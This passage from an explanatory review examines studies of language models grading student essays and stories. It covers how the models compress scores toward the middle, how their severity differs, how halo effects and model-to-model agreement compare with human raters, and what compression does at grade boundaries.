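Llama's scores fell on all 11 dimensions as the stories' perplexity rose. The relationship was weak for creativity and surprise but moderate for originality and novelty, even though one might expect original stories to have high perplexity.

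This is partly because perplexity measures surprise in the wording, one token at a time. A good plot twist can be written in predictable sentences, and a typo or clumsy phrase raises perplexity without making the story more original. Readers also gave slightly lower scores to less predictable stories, with correlations of −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration.

Mixing human and model writing probably also contributed to the negative correlation between perplexity and scores. Model-written prose tends to be predictable to other models, and in this study Llama gave it higher average scores on every dimension, so combining the two sets would produce a negative correlation even if perplexity made no difference within either. The correlation was very weak and slightly positive among the model-written stories alone, but it stayed negative among the human-written ones, so the mixture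 can't be the whole explanation.

The study is also unclear about which model calculated the perplexity. According to the results section, it was the grader itself, but the methods section lists Llama 3 8B, a smaller model.

### How do models score stories by schoolchildren?

Studies of school writing show that models do not always cluster their scores at the top. *Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2024) used 20 stories by German pupils in Years 7 and 8. The younger pupils based theirs on Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", and the older ones on paintings by Edward Hopper. Thirty-seven teachers rated the stories, giving each an average of 5.45 ratings. Five models scored each story ten times on the same six-point scale, without examples, and the table uses the average of each model's ten scores.

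| Grader | Average overall score | Standard deviation | Spread ratio | Rank correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 3.65 | 0.86 | 1.00 | |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.85 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 4.34 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| o1 | 4.41 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.55 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.60 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

The best model, o1, gave scores that were about three-quarters of a point too high and somewhat bunched together, but it ranked the stories much as the teachers did. GPT-3.5's scores had nearly the same spread as the teachers' scores, but it ranked the stories less accurately, so a wide spread doesn't guarantee accurate ranking.

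Llama 3's ten scores for the same story showed almost no consistency (intraclass correlation of −0.04). Averaging nearly random scores pulls every story toward the same number, so Llama 3's averages gathered around the midpoint of 3.5, which looks like central tendency. A single score would have varied more but been no more accurate.

The rubric had no separate criterion for creativity. The closest criteria were vivid imagery, a suspenseful introduction and a main part that builds to a turning point. The rank correlation between o1's scores and the teachers' was 0.74 for imagery, but only 0.13 for the introduction and 0.47 for the main part. The model's scores were also most compressed for the introduction and the main part, with spread ratios of 0.70 and 0.56. Poor ranking and narrow scores also occurred together in the website study.

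Seßler and colleagues conclude that models are better at judging language than content. The correlations for o1 only partly support this, because they were also high for two content criteria, the headline (0.70) and the conclusion (0.71).

A much larger study found true central tendency. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 1,500 stories that American pupils in Grades 6 to 8 wrote based on a passage they had read. The rubric ran from 0 to 4 and covered character, events, description and correct language.

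When prompted to reason step by step, the model gave 59% of the stories a 2, while human raters gave 20% that score. The spread ratio, calculated from the published counts, was 0.56. Of the 294 stories that human raters gave a 4, the model gave 239 a 2 and only 34 a 4. The best writers lost far more points here than in the forum study, where nearly everyone got top marks.

The model gave a higher score to 218 of the 301 stories that humans scored 0. The rubric reserves a 0 for problems such as copying the source text, going off topic or writing too little to score, so the model may often have missed these problems.

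Two trained raters scored every story, and their agreement (QWK) was at least 0.94 in each grade, so unreliable human scores can't explain these results. Adding scored examples and a fuller explanation of the task to the prompt reduced the clustering of scores but did not remove it.

### What happened when originality had its own mark?

In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025) studied 67 essays from a master's course in psychology at an Italian university. Each student had designed an original programme to improve people's well-being. Originality was worth 8 of the 30 marks, with the rest for coherence, relevance and feasibility. Five models scored every essay three times.

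| Grader | Average total out of 30 | Standard deviation | Spread ratio | Rank correlation with human originality marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 26.3 | 2.17 | 1.00 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.1 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 27.7 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek Prover v2 | 26.8 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 25.6 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

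All five models scored the essays within a very narrow range, and the scores from Claude and Gemini clustered at the top of the scale. The human raters gave the weakest essay 19, but no model gave any essay an average below 24. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 gave every essay full marks for relevance. The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between each model's total scores and the human totals was between −0.04 and 0.02, which is no better than chance.

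The models did worse on coherence than on originality. All five models' scores for originality had a small positive correlation with the human marks, while their correlations for coherence ranged from −0.12 to 0.01. Only Claude's result for originality was statistically significant, and one such result could easily occur by chance among the 16 correlations that Gaggioli and colleagues calculated for separate criteria.

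The human marks were a poor test of the models, though, because they also bunched near the top, with a median of 27 out of 30. The researchers could not calculate how closely the two human raters agreed because nobody had recorded who gave which mark. The prompt also encouraged generosity, with instructions to "acknowledge attempts at innovation, even if imperfect" and to remember that the writers were students. The study gives good evidence that the models' scores bunched together, but weaker evidence about whether the models could recognise an original idea.

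### How much do readers agree about creativity?

The Korean essays show that human scores can be a weak benchmark for creativity. Park and Han measured agreement among the three undergraduate readers with an intraclass correlation. The reliability of one reader was 0.605 for the total score, 0.185 for creative content, and 0.158 for creative expression.

Even a perfect grader's scores could correlate with a single reader's scores only up to roughly the square root of that reader's reliability. For creative content, that limit is about 0.43. Averaging all three readers' scores raises it to about 0.64.

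The rubric may have made agreement harder. It offered only 0 or 10 points for creative content, so readers with slightly different opinions could end up ten points apart. While scoring each essay, the readers also guessed whether a person or a model had written it, and their guesses may have affected their scores. On average, they gave the students' essays 4.4 points for creative content and the models' essays 1.4. But one of the three readers gave the highest average to essays by a model, Qwen2.

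The forum stories had about 2.2 readers each. If those readers agreed about creativity only as much as the Korean undergraduates did, even a perfect grader's scores would have an ordinary correlation of at most about 0.58 with the readers' average scores. Llama's weak results therefore partly reflect the difficulty of measuring creativity with so few readers.

### Do newer models do better?

Early models applied the Torrance Test of Creative Writing very poorly. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, report that scores from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had near-zero correlations with experts' scores. The experts agreed moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.41.

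More recent models have had mixed results on very short literary texts. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score 200 Persian texts. Many were only one sentence long, such as "The sea of my heart is overflowing with the waves of your eyes" (in translation). People wrote half of the texts, and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. Five human readers rated the same texts from 1 to 3.

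| Quality | Average rank correlation with readers, human-written texts | Average rank correlation with readers, model-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Fluency (variety of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The models did best on originality and worst on emotional force and attractiveness, which makes it hard to argue that they can judge detail but not originality. The human ratings supported one of the findings about the forum stories, because readers' creativity scores were much more closely related to originality (0.58) than to elaboration (0.25).

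Human ratings can also follow surface features. The number of different content words in a text correlated at 0.67 with readers' scores for elaboration, since adding detail to texts this short usually means adding words. On the human-written texts, this count tracked readers' elaboration scores more closely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best overall grader of the seven, did.

The scores depended heavily on how the questions were worded. When Modarres and colleagues paraphrased the questions without changing the criteria, Claude's new scores correlated with its original ones at only 0.36 for elaboration and 0.33 for fluency. These correlations were about as weak as the seven models' average agreement with the human readers.

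## How far do scores bunch together on student essays?

Khan and colleagues compared scores for ten posters, and Feklistova and Kašnikov used nine websites. In samples this small, one unusual mark can change the result, and there is hardly any very weak or very strong work to examine separately. Essays are much easier to collect in large numbers because universities keep them with their marks, and researchers can use several large collections of scored school essays.

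These essays are limited evidence about creative work because they test argument more than invention. A pupil who writes about driverless cars after reading an article on them can score well without an original idea. But like creative work, essays have no answer key, and human markers often disagree about them, so they are a reasonable place to measure how far scores bunch together.

### How narrow are the marks on university essays?

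In 2026, OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment* tested three models on 761 psychology essays that 125 students had submitted for real assessments at three UK universities. OPRAISE is a research project on automated marking, and its members include Corsi and Abo-Tabik, who also worked on the test of 27 marking prompts. The team used 153 of the essays to pick the best prompt for each model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each marked every essay out of 100, and the team compared their marks with the students' official marks.

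All the models' marks were less spread out than the human marks. The ratio of model spread to human spread ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. On average, every model gave several points less than human markers to essays the humans had marked at 75, and several points more to essays they had marked at 50. Model and human marks matched in the upper 50s to low 60s, near the middle of each university's marks. The pattern persisted even though some of the 27 prompts warned the models against it.

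Some of this may come from errors in the human marks, which can widen their spread and make even a flawless grader look compressed. Errors alone could produce a ratio of 0.82 if the reliability of the human marks were about 0.67, which is plausible for university essays. A ratio of 0.47 would require a reliability of about 0.22. Claude's marks at Nottingham may therefore be spread about as widely as the real differences between the essays, but Gemini's at Cambridge are almost certainly too narrow.

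Agreement was best at Cambridge, where Gemini's marks were most compressed, so a narrow spread did not always come with poor agreement. The table shows results for a weighted average of the three models' marks.

| University | Essays | Same degree class as the human mark | Average gap in marks | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
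| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

In a smaller study, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), scores bunched more tightly. The study used 50 essays of about 1,500 words by first-year bioscience students, each with a log of how the student had researched it. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria, such as content, organisation and presentation. Two versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant) marked the same criteria under four conditions, ranging from the rubric alone to the rubric plus human marks and feedback as guidance.

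In all eight combinations of model and condition, the models' marks varied less than the academics' marks on every criterion, with between 28% and 76% of the human variability. Within each combination, the proportional reduction was about the same for every criterion, so the bunching was not confined to the criteria that need the most interpretation.

The models' average overall marks looked much better, ranging from 3.6 points below the academics' average of 66.1 to 7.3 above it. For individual essays, though, the gap between a model's overall mark and the academic's ranged from −24 to +21 points. Based on the statistical model Kay and colleagues fitted to the data, ChatGPT would mark an essay about 16 points higher than a human who gave it 50, and about 13 points lower than a human who gave it 80.

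Those two predictions put the essays at about 66 and 67. In other words, a 30-point difference between two essays almost disappeared, which is more than a narrow spread can explain. In an ordinary regression, the slope of the model's marks against the human marks is

$$b = r \times k,$$

where $r$ is the correlation and $k$ is the spread ratio. The slope here was 0.038. With $k$ between 0.28 and 0.76, the correlation would be only about 0.05 to 0.14. The published regression had other terms in it, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that ChatGPT was bad at telling which essays were better as well as reluctant to spread its marks. If it had ranked the essays perfectly and merely halved the spread, an essay 16 points below average would have gained 8 points.

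Two features of the design probably exaggerate the compression. Kay and colleagues chose the 50 essays to cover a wide range of the same marks they later used as the benchmark, so some essays will have been included because a marker was unusually harsh or kind. Their statistical model also gave each essay a baseline shared by all nine sets of marks, eight of which came from ChatGPT, so some of the extra variability attributed to the human marks may be disagreement with ChatGPT.

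### What happens to the best and worst school essays?

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) ran a much bigger test on American school essays. They drew 1,000 essays at random from ASAP 2.0, a public collection of arguments that students in Grades 6 to 10 wrote from source texts. Human raters had scored each essay from 1 to 6. Eighteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored the essays using the official rubric and no examples. Many of the models were released in 2026, and the largest had 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

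Human raters gave 85% of the essays a 2, 3 or 4, so their scores were already bunched. The models gave those scores 97% of the time. The median model had a spread ratio of 0.62.

The models gave an average score of 4.00 to the ten essays that people scored 6, and 2.15 to the 79 essays that people scored 1. The best essays lost more points than the worst ones gained, mainly because the average human score was 2.94, which is about three points from a 6 but only two from a 1. The median model matched the human score on 3% of the essays that people scored 5 or 6, and on 8% of those they scored 1.

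Rangel and Davalos found bunched scores in every model family they tested, in both small and very large models and in both older and newer releases.

### Could errors in the human marks explain this?

The highest and lowest human scores are partly due to chance, so regression toward the mean could explain part of the pattern. Agreement between human raters gives a rough estimate of this effect on the school essays. Their QWK was 0.745 for ASAP 2.0 as a whole. If two raters use the scale in the same way, their correlation is about equal to their QWK, and a second rater's scores for the highest- and lowest-scored essays would fall about a quarter of the way back toward the overall average. That would give an average of 5.2 for the essays scored 6 and 1.5 for those scored 1. The models' averages were 4.00 and 2.15, so ordinary rating error could explain less than half of the shift at either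 end.

Sunkavalli tested this more directly in an audit, fixing the hypotheses and methods before collecting data. On the Brazilian exam essays, which are scored out of 1,000, the twelve models scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Luck in the human scores may have contributed to these gaps, because the same scores were used both to sort the essays and as the benchmark.

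Sunkavalli had scores from two independent raters for four sets of American school essays. Sunkavalli used the first rater's scores to sort the essays into bands from weak to strong and the second rater's scores as the benchmark, so that a lucky score from the first rater could no longer create the pattern.

In two of the four sets, all eleven models tested became harsher relative to the second rater as the essays got better, which is real compression. The median change was 0.72 points on a five-point range in one set and 3.28 points on a 12-point range in the other. The third set had no such pattern. The pattern reversed in the fourth, where the models became more generous as the essays improved, by a median of 2.04 points on a 25-point range.

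That fourth set is closest to creative work because it consists of long narratives. Xiong and colleagues found strong central tendency in the scores for 1,500 stories by pupils of a similar age, so the fourth set doesn't show that stories are immune. Their study used a different model, a shorter scale and human raters who agreed far more closely. Still, the reversal means we can't assume that a narrow spread of scores on essays will carry over to narrative writing.

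### Have newer models spread their scores more widely?

Early tests of ChatGPT showed some bunching, though not everywhere. In *Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?*, Tate and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) score three collections of school essays from 1 to 6. They noticed that it gave fewer 1s and 6s than people did, and suggested that its training data might contain more average writing than very good or very bad writing. The standard deviations they published give more mixed evidence of bunching.

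| Essays | Number | Human standard deviation | GPT-3.5 standard deviation | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History arguments from sources | 493 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Arguments about literature | 344 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Persuasive essays on mixed topics | 949 | 1.20 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

GPT-3.5's scores on the history essays were not compressed, but they agreed only moderately with human scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.52 compared with 0.79 between human raters. The benchmark for the first two collections was an average of two or more human scores, which narrows the human spread, while the third used a single score. This difference may explain part of the lower ratio in the third collection.

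*Grading the Graders* (Wetzler, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with eight instructors on 186 essays from an introductory psychology course. On average, GPT-3.5 gave higher scores than the instructors and GPT-4o's scores were close to theirs, but both models scored weak essays higher and strong essays lower than the instructors did.

Their method included a Bland–Altman analysis, which compares the difference between two graders' scores with the average of the two. This is a better test for compression than comparing the difference with the human score alone. If $m$ is the model's score and $h$ is the human score, then

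$$\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(m-h,\ \frac{m+h}{2}\right)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(m)-\operatorname{Var}(h)}{2}.$$

The difference therefore trends downward only if the model's scores vary less than the human ones. Two graders with equal spreads would show no trend, however often they disagreed. Errors in the human scores can still inflate the human spread, but they can't create a trend if both graders are equally noisy.

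Later models don't clearly bunch their scores less. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, ran Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, on all 24,728 essays in ASAP 2.0. With the full rubric, its scores had a spread ratio of 0.90 and a QWK of 0.601. Among the 18 open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested on the same collection, the highest QWK was 0.604 and the median spread ratio was only 0.62. The prompts differed, so the comparison isn't exact.

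The strongest closed models might be an exception. Rangel and Davalos ran four of Anthropic's models on the first 50 essays in their sample. Claude Fable 5.1 had a QWK of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.734, about the same as the 0.745 between human raters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 0.613 and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 got 0.511.

These figures are very uncertain because they come from only 50 essays. The 95% interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85 and overlaps with the intervals for the best open-weight models. If the first 50 essays resemble the rest of the sample, only about four have a human score of 5 or 6 and about four have a 1, so there is very little evidence about the ends of the scale, where compression does the most harm.

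Rangel and Davalos's appendix gives the QWK and its interval for the closed models, but not their score distributions or spread ratios. Their finding that every model compresses its scores therefore covers only the 18 open-weight models. It is possible to work out what a QWK of 0.748 would allow, though. Suppose Fable 5.1 had the right average and a spread ratio of 0.62, like the median open-weight model. Its correlation with the human scores would have to be

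$$r=\frac{0.748\,(1+0.62^2)}{2\times0.62}\approx0.84.$$

That is higher than the correlation of about 0.75 between two human raters, but a strong model could conceivably reach it. If Fable 5.1's scores instead correlated with the human scores at 0.75, as a second rater's would, its spread ratio would have to be at least 0.93. The same result could come from a grader that ranks essays extremely well but bunches its scores, or from one that hardly bunches them. A few hundred essays with published score counts would be enough to tell which.

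### Are models equally strict?

Scores are compressed in most of these studies, but some models grade more harshly than people on average and others more leniently. Among Rangel and Davalos's 18 models, the average score ranged from 0.49 points below the human average to 0.28 above it, and 12 were harsher than people. The averages for two versions of DeepSeek-V4 differed by about a third of a point. Kimi-K2.6's average was only 0.01 points below the human average, but its scores were compressed like the others'.

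Sunkavalli found much larger differences. On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 was the most lenient of the 12 models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, 219 points apart. Only Llama 3.3 was more generous than the human reference. In all four sets of American essays, all 11 models gave lower average scores than the two trained raters. The most lenient and harshest models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two raters' averages differed by 1% or less.

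That comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because the widest gap among 11 graders will usually exceed the gap between two. Sunkavalli compared standard deviations instead and found that the models' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

Severity can also change when a company updates its model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that switched versions halfway through a year could mistake the change for a fall or rise in the quality of its students' work.

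Reports that language models grade harshly or leniently therefore mostly describe a particular model on a particular task. The same model can also be harsh on one criterion and fair on another. Kucia and colleagues measured this on two collections of essays by learners of English and on the ASAP 2.0 essays. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B with the full rubrics. Overall quality is scored from 1 to 6, and the other criteria from 1 to 5. The spread ratios come from the published standard deviations.

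| Criterion | Average difference from human score | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Content | +0.02 | 0.72 |
| Organisation | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| Cohesion | −0.55 | 0.83 |
| Language | −0.62 | 0.91 |
| Vocabulary | −0.67 | 0.71 |
| Syntax | −0.73 | 0.76 |
| Grammar | −0.95 | 0.54 |
| Conventions (such as spelling and punctuation) | −1.03 | 0.72 |
| Phraseology (choice of phrases) | −1.07 | 0.59 |

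The model was about a full point too harsh on grammar, conventions and phraseology, but its content scores were almost exactly right on average. Kucia and colleagues suggest that it concentrates on formal correctness, while people forgive mistakes when the meaning is clear. They also note that the prompts didn't say the writers were learning English, so the model may have judged them by the standard of a native speaker.

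Harsh scoring and bunched scores did not always occur together. The model's average for content nearly matched the human average, but its scores had only 72% of the human spread. For language, the model scored more than half a point too low on average, but its spread was close to the human one. A teacher who checked only the average for content would miss that the model scored weak and strong ideas too similarly.

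### Does one good quality lift all the scores?

Tutone and colleagues saw signs of a halo effect when Llama 3.3 scored several qualities of a story at once. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so similar scores across criteria don't prove a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to estimate what each score should be, given the essay's quality, the grader's severity and the criterion's difficulty. He then subtracted these estimates from the actual scores and measured halo as the remaining correlation between criteria.

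In the planned comparison, the models appeared to do worse than human raters, with an average halo of 0.26 on the Brazilian essays compared with 0.15 for the humans on two sets of American essays. Because the languages, rubrics and essays all differed, Sunkavalli added a second test in which models and people scored the same American essays on the same criteria.

The median model showed less halo than either human rater on both sets of essays. On the first set, the median model had a halo of 0.19, while the two raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the median model had 0.37 and the raters had 0.53 and 0.59. No model exceeded the higher of the two raters' values on either set.

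Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the second test came after the first result was known. The estimates also depend heavily on how halo is calculated. Including the models' scores in the calculation raised the same human raters' halo from between 0 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59. These results provide no good evidence that models show more halo than trained people.

### Do models agree with each other more than with people?

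In the psychology study, the models agreed with one another much more closely than with human markers. Each pair of models had a QWK above 0.74, while the models' combined marks had a QWK of 0.33 to 0.61 with the human marks. When the models marked 100 essays repeatedly over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%.

A university that uses one model to check another could easily mistake this agreement for accuracy when both models pull the scores of weak and strong essays toward the middle. OPRAISE found that combining the three models did not remove this compression, because all three had it.

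Some of the gap comes from random variation in the human marks, which depend partly on who happened to read the essay. A model that gives the same essay the same mark every day has very little random error. Two consistent graders can therefore agree more closely with each other than with the human marks, even if both are judging the right things.

On the school essays, the gap between how well models agreed with each other and how well they agreed with people was much smaller. The median QWK was 0.529 between two of Rangel and Davalos's models and 0.481 between a model and the human scores. Models from the same family agreed more, with a median of 0.630. The models that agreed best with people also agreed best with other models, while the weak ones disagreed with nearly all other scorers, human or model. The three models in the psychology study were all strong, which may be one reason they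 agreed so closely.

### Which studies found a different pattern?

Two studies each found only half of the usual pattern. In one of them, *Utilizing large language models for EFL essay grading* (Yavuz, Çelik and Yavaş Çelik, 2024), 15 instructors, GPT-4 and Google's Bard scored essays by Turkish university students learning English. According to Kay and colleagues, the models' scores were closer to the instructors' for low marks than for average or good marks, which counts against the idea that models always overrate weak work.

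However, the study used only three essays, one poor, one average and one good. The models scored each essay ten times, but repeated scoring can't show whether they would score other poor essays the same way. Kay and colleagues also list the study among those that found compressed marks, so it is an exception only at the bottom of the scale.

The other exception is a 2025 study by Usher and Faraon, in which the best work was apparently not marked down. According to Kay and colleagues, the study found that ChatGPT gave weak student projects higher marks than the instructor did, but its marks came closer to the instructor's as the projects improved. The projects were questionnaires that students had designed in teams, and Kay and colleagues suggest that such structured work is easier to match to a rubric than an essay is.

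These results show that models don't always overrate the worst work and underrate the best. GPT-3.5 also spread its scores on the history essays as widely as people did, and Sunkavalli's check found no compression on two sets of school essays. Compression is common on essays, but a teacher would have to test for it on the assignment in question.

### What do these errors do at grade boundaries?

UK universities usually award a first for marks of 70 or more, an upper second from 60, a lower second from 50 and a third from 40. OPRAISE concludes that models are least accurate where decisions matter most, at the boundaries between firsts and upper seconds and between passes and fails. Compression causes little average error at the 60 boundary because it is close to the mark at which models and humans agree on average.

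A simple example shows how much damage compression could do to good students even if a model ranked every essay perfectly. Suppose the human marks have an average of 62 and a standard deviation of 8, in the familiar bell shape, and the model has the same average but a spread ratio of 0.6. The model's mark for an essay with human mark $h$ is then

$$m = 62 + 0.6\,(h-62).$$

An essay would need a human mark of just over 75 to get a first from the model, so the share of firsts would fall from about 16% to 5%. An essay with a human mark of 43, a third, would get about 51, a lower second. The ranking of the students and the average mark would still match the human marking exactly.

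Real graders also rank some essays wrongly. Kay and colleagues' predictions would give an upper second both to an essay that the academic marked at 80 and to one marked at 50. In the psychology study, the class based on the combined marks matched the human one for 63% of essays at Cambridge but only 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. At least two of the three models gave the same class for more than 99% of essays, but all three did so for only 56%, so many students' results would depend on which model their university used.

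When the pass mark is near the middle of the scale, overall severity can do more harm than bunched scores. Sunkavalli tried a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 on the Brazilian essays. Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harsher models, wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged against the human reference scores. For one set of American essays, Sunkavalli set the pass mark at 4 out of 6 and used the second human rater's decisions as the benchmark. By that standard, the first rater wrongly failed 4% of all the essays, while the models wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of 66%.

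## Why would scores bunch together?

A grader that puts some essays in the wrong order can score weak essays too high and strong essays too low, even if it uses the whole scale. These ordering errors account for a good part of the pattern in the essay studies, so it makes sense to work out how large their effect is before looking for causes inside the model.

### How much comes from imperfect ranking?

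Suppose human raters score ten essays 6 out of 6, and a second grader partly disagrees about which essays are best. The second grader can't score any of the ten above 6, so every disagreement lowers a score. Likewise, every disagreement about an essay that the human raters scored 1 raises its score. The second grader's average for each group will therefore be closer to the middle than the human scores, even if that grader gives as many 1s and 6s as people do. This effect, called regression toward the mean, would also happen on a scale with no top or bottom, because the work that one judge ranks highest will usually rank a little lower with anyone who doesn't fully agree.

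The slope from the previous section, correlation times spread ratio, gives the size of the effect. For essays with human score $h$, the model's average score is roughly

$$\hat m = \bar m + r\,k\,(h-\bar h),$$

where $\bar m$ and $\bar h$ are the model's and the humans' overall averages. With a slope of 1, every essay would keep its distance from the average. An imperfect grader has a correlation below 1, so its slope is below 1 even when its scores are spread as widely as the human ones.

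The 1,000 school essays that Rangel and Davalos used can show how this works. Human scores averaged 2.94. The median model had a rank correlation of 0.53 with them and a spread ratio of 0.62, which gives a slope of about 0.329. If the models had the same overall average as the human raters, their average scores for the 6s and the 1s should be

$$2.94 + 0.329\,(6-2.94) \approx 3.9 \quad\text{and}\quad 2.94 + 0.329\,(1-2.94) \approx 2.3.$$

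The models averaged 4.00 and 2.15. Both figures are close to what the correlation and the spread ratio predict, so explaining them doesn't require a separate tendency to avoid the ends of the scale.

The same formula shows what would happen if only one of the two faults went away.

| Grader | Correlation | Spread ratio | Slope | Average for the 6s | Average for the 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median model, predicted | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
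| Same ranking, full spread | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Perfect ranking, same narrow spread | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

The best essays now lose 2.1 points. Stretching the scores to a full spread would only reduce that loss to about 1.4 points, while perfect ranking with the same narrow spread would reduce it to about 1.2. Weak ranking therefore contributes somewhat more to the loss than the narrow spread does.

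These figures are approximate. They combine medians from 18 models, and no one model necessarily has both median values. The formula also calls for an ordinary correlation, while 0.53 is a rank correlation, and only ten essays had a human score of 6. Still, the approximation should be close, because putting the two medians into the formula for QWK gives 0.47, and Rangel and Davalos report a median of 0.481.

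### What if the human score was partly luck?

So far the calculation treats the human score as the essay's true quality, but scores also partly reflect luck. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) models a midterm and a final exam. In an ordinary year, about 31% of students' scores would rise or fall by ten points or more between the two exams through luck alone. The students with the best midterms had more than their share of good luck, so as a group they tend to score lower on the final.

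Essays that one marker scored highest are like those midterms. As in the earlier examples, noise would limit a flawless grader's correlation and spread ratio to the square root of the human scores' reliability, $\rho$. Its slope would therefore be

$$\sqrt{\rho}\times\sqrt{\rho} = \rho.$$

The agreement of 0.745 between human raters on the school essays suggests that their scores are about that reliable. Dividing the median model's slope of 0.329 by this reliability gives about 0.44, so an essay that deserved to be three points above average would get a score only about 1.3 points above average. Random error in the human scores makes the models look worse than they are, but most of the problem remains after correcting for it.

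When markers are less reliable, we may learn nothing about the model from a flat slope. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, a single marker's scores for a set of physics essays had a reliability of only 0.035. If one of those markers scored a set 20 points above average, a flawless grader would score it less than one point above average.

This complicates the very flat slope of 0.038 that Kay and colleagues found for ChatGPT on bioscience essays. Only one person marked each essay, so the reliability of the human marks can't be calculated, and they suggest using a consensus of several markers in future. Randomness in ChatGPT's marks can't be the main reason for the flat slope, because its overall marks were very consistent when it marked 15 of the essays five times each. The intraclass correlation was 0.97 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for GPT-5.1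 Instant.

Human marks can also make a model's bunching harder to see. If most students score near the maximum, the human marks vary little too, so the model's bunched scores look less unusual. This may have happened with the Italian master's students' essays.

### Is a narrow spread the best guess?

Someone who can't judge an essay very accurately has a good reason to stay near the average. A common way to penalise a wrong guess is to square it, so that large misses count much more than small ones. With $\bar d$ for the average difference from the human scores and $s_h$ for their standard deviation, the average squared error is

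$$\bar d^{\,2} + s_h^2\,(1 + k^2 - 2rk).$$

For a given correlation $r$, the squared error is smallest when there is no average difference and the spread ratio $k$ equals $r$. A grader with a correlation of 0.53 should therefore use only 53% of the human spread, which would make its squared error 0.72 times the human variance. Using the full spread would raise the error to 0.94 times the variance, only slightly below the 1.00 it would get by giving every essay the class average. With a correlation below 0.5, using the full spread is worse than giving every essay the class average.

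QWK, by contrast, is higher with the full spread. If the averages match and the correlation is fixed at 0.53, QWK is 0.44 with the narrow spread and 0.53 with the full one. So bunching can make a grader look better or worse, depending on the measure.

Judged by squared error, the median model spread its scores for the school essays slightly more widely than its correlation justified, with a spread ratio of 0.62. GPT-3.5 spread its scores for the German pupils' stories much too widely, with a spread ratio of 0.94 and a rank correlation of 0.42. The clearest case of unnecessary bunching is GPT-4's marking of lighting projects without a rubric, where the spread ratio was 0.32 and the correlation 0.87, although one very weak project accounts for much of that correlation.

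Bunched scores don't necessarily mean that models are deliberately making cautious guesses. In a University of Cambridge announcement about the psychology essays, Alexandru Marcoci, one of the researchers, links the models' middling marks to the fact that they are "based on statistical predictions". But language models mostly learn to predict the next piece of text, whereas the squared-error argument is about predicting teachers' scores, which the models in these studies had usually never seen. To make the best guess at those scores, a model would need the class average, the spread of the marks and a measure of how accurate its own judgement was.

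A prompted model may therefore bunch its scores as a cautious guesser would, but for a different reason. A cautious guesser's scores should gather around the human average, as the model scores roughly did on the psychology essays. Llama 3.3's creativity scores for the forum stories instead clustered at the top of the scale, while people's scores averaged near the middle.

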